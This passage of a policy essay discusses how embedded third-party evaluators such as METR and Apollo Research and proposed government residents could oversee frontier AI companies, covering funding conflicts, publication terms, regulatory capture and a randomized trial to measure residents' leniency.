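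Evaluators provide overlapping supervision only if some of them examine the same things. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a separate focus for each of the four organisations with which OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026. Goodfire, for example, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and METR come closest to overlapping, because both will look for misaligned behaviour in training. If an evaluator accepts a bad explanation on a topic that only it covers, the others are unlikely to notice.

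*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the policy group ARI, is closer to what Wills has in mind. It would start with government examinations and add private verifiers once enough qualified ones exist. Two examiners would then assess each area of risk, and any marked difference between their assessments would lead to a review.

### Government residents and third-party evaluators

Wills warns that supervisors are especially likely to defer to companies that could pay them much more than the government does. An agency can offer public service and authority instead, but it may still lose people. Third-party evaluators have more freedom to set salaries. METR, which takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

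Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. These rules are sensible, but a company that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire a different evaluator.

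ARI and Rosenbacke et al. would both solve this with a common fund, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly. ARI would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one developer. The cap could not be very strict in such a small industry, because an evaluator whose only income was equal fees from five companies would get 20% from each.

Government residents could have much stronger powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator with only a desk and the right to publish is really an auditor. They would add independent pay, escalating measures, and authority to stop a few specified actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The arrangement could begin with a contract, though they think it would need a law to last.

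Supervisors also have to be willing to use such powers. As Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had been worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023. The power to stop a training run could make capture more likely, because the company would have more reason to win the resident over and she would know how much a mistaken order would hurt people she saw every day.

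Third-party evaluators mostly depend on publication, and the terms on which they publish vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which METR published in October 2026. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

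Apollo Research accepted a more awkward condition at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes its announcement that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it restricts the use of conversations, which are the main reason to have a resident. A government resident could report a worrying remark to her agency in confidence and demand the records.

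A government resident would probably arrive with fewer friends at the company than an experienced evaluator would, but she might depend more on its staff to explain what she saw. The evaluator can better tell when an explanation is wrong, though he may have known the person giving it for years.

A mandate would let evaluators become more adversarial, as Leicht argues. But a law that forced OpenAI to admit METR would not change whom METR's staff know or where they work when they are not at OpenAI. Because these social ties would remain, Leicht concludes that the government would have to oversee the evaluators. The government would therefore need some expertise of its own, which Leicht had hoped it would not have to build first.

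Gyges takes a much harsher view, arguing that METR was never meaningfully independent and would fail the standards that apply to accountants. The ties are real, but Gyges does not show that they changed any of METR's conclusions. METR also opens its assessment of Anthropic by stating how much of the key evidence is missing, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to emphasise.

A mandate would also achieve less if companies could choose among approved evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a company's safety. An insurer would have good reason to doubt a comforting explanation, but if it were sincerely convinced, it would charge too little. In the final stage of ARI's plan, the company would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government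 would assign another.

Putting a government resident and an independent evaluator in the same company seems better than relying on either alone. The resident could compel answers, and the evaluator could tell her when an answer made no technical sense. They should write down their conclusions separately before comparing them.

### Testing the remedies from the first postings

An agency about to send out its first residents could learn much more than regulators in older industries did, because it could assign some of the remedies at random. The 40 residents in the staffing example would be enough for a small trial.

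Before her first day, each resident would judge a set of invented incidents, such as a skipped safety test or a gap in monitoring. Each incident would be randomly attributed to either the company she was about to join or a rival. She would repeat the exercise with new incidents every six months. If she became more lenient toward her own company than toward rivals, that would be fairly direct evidence of cognitive capture. Unlike a questionnaire, the exercise would not rely on her assessment of herself. However, she might guess its purpose, and it could miss leniency that comes from friendship, because her judgements would not affect her colleagues.

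The agency would then test two remedies in the residents' real work: writing findings at a separate office, and having an outside reviewer question every finding that a resident wants to drop. At each company, two of the eight residents would get neither remedy, two only the separate office, two only the reviewer, and two both. Across the five companies, each remedy would go to 20 of the 40 residents. Unlike the experiment in Gujarat, this design could separate the effects of the remedies.

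The agency could also draw lots to decide which half of the posts first change hands after 18 months and which half after three years. Newcomers and veterans would then be working at the same company in the same month, so a new model or monitoring system would affect both groups and could not explain a difference between them.

To measure the results, a visiting team would re-examine a sample of each resident's work without seeing her conclusions, then count the problems she had missed, underrated or exaggerated. Paired examinations like ARI's would produce much of this information anyway.

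The trial could detect only large effects. Suppose the visiting team checks 20 problems for each resident over two years, residents without a given remedy miss a third of them, and some residents are somewhat more careful than others (an intraclass correlation of 0.1). The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting the remedy's effect only if the remedy cut the share missed to about a fifth. Residents also talk to one another, so those without a reviewer might pick up the reviewer's questions from colleagues, which would make the remedy look weaker than it is. A disappointing result would not prove a remedy useless, so the agency should combine results from several rounds of postings.

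The agency would have an interest in finding its residents objective, so someone else, perhaps GAO, should analyse the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a useful rule from medical trials, which is to write down the criteria for passing before the work begins.

Some of this could start without a government agency. Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI. Twelve people are too few for a trial, but they could record every finding they drop. New members could also judge the invented incidents before they start, which would provide a baseline that people who have already spent months at a company no longer can.
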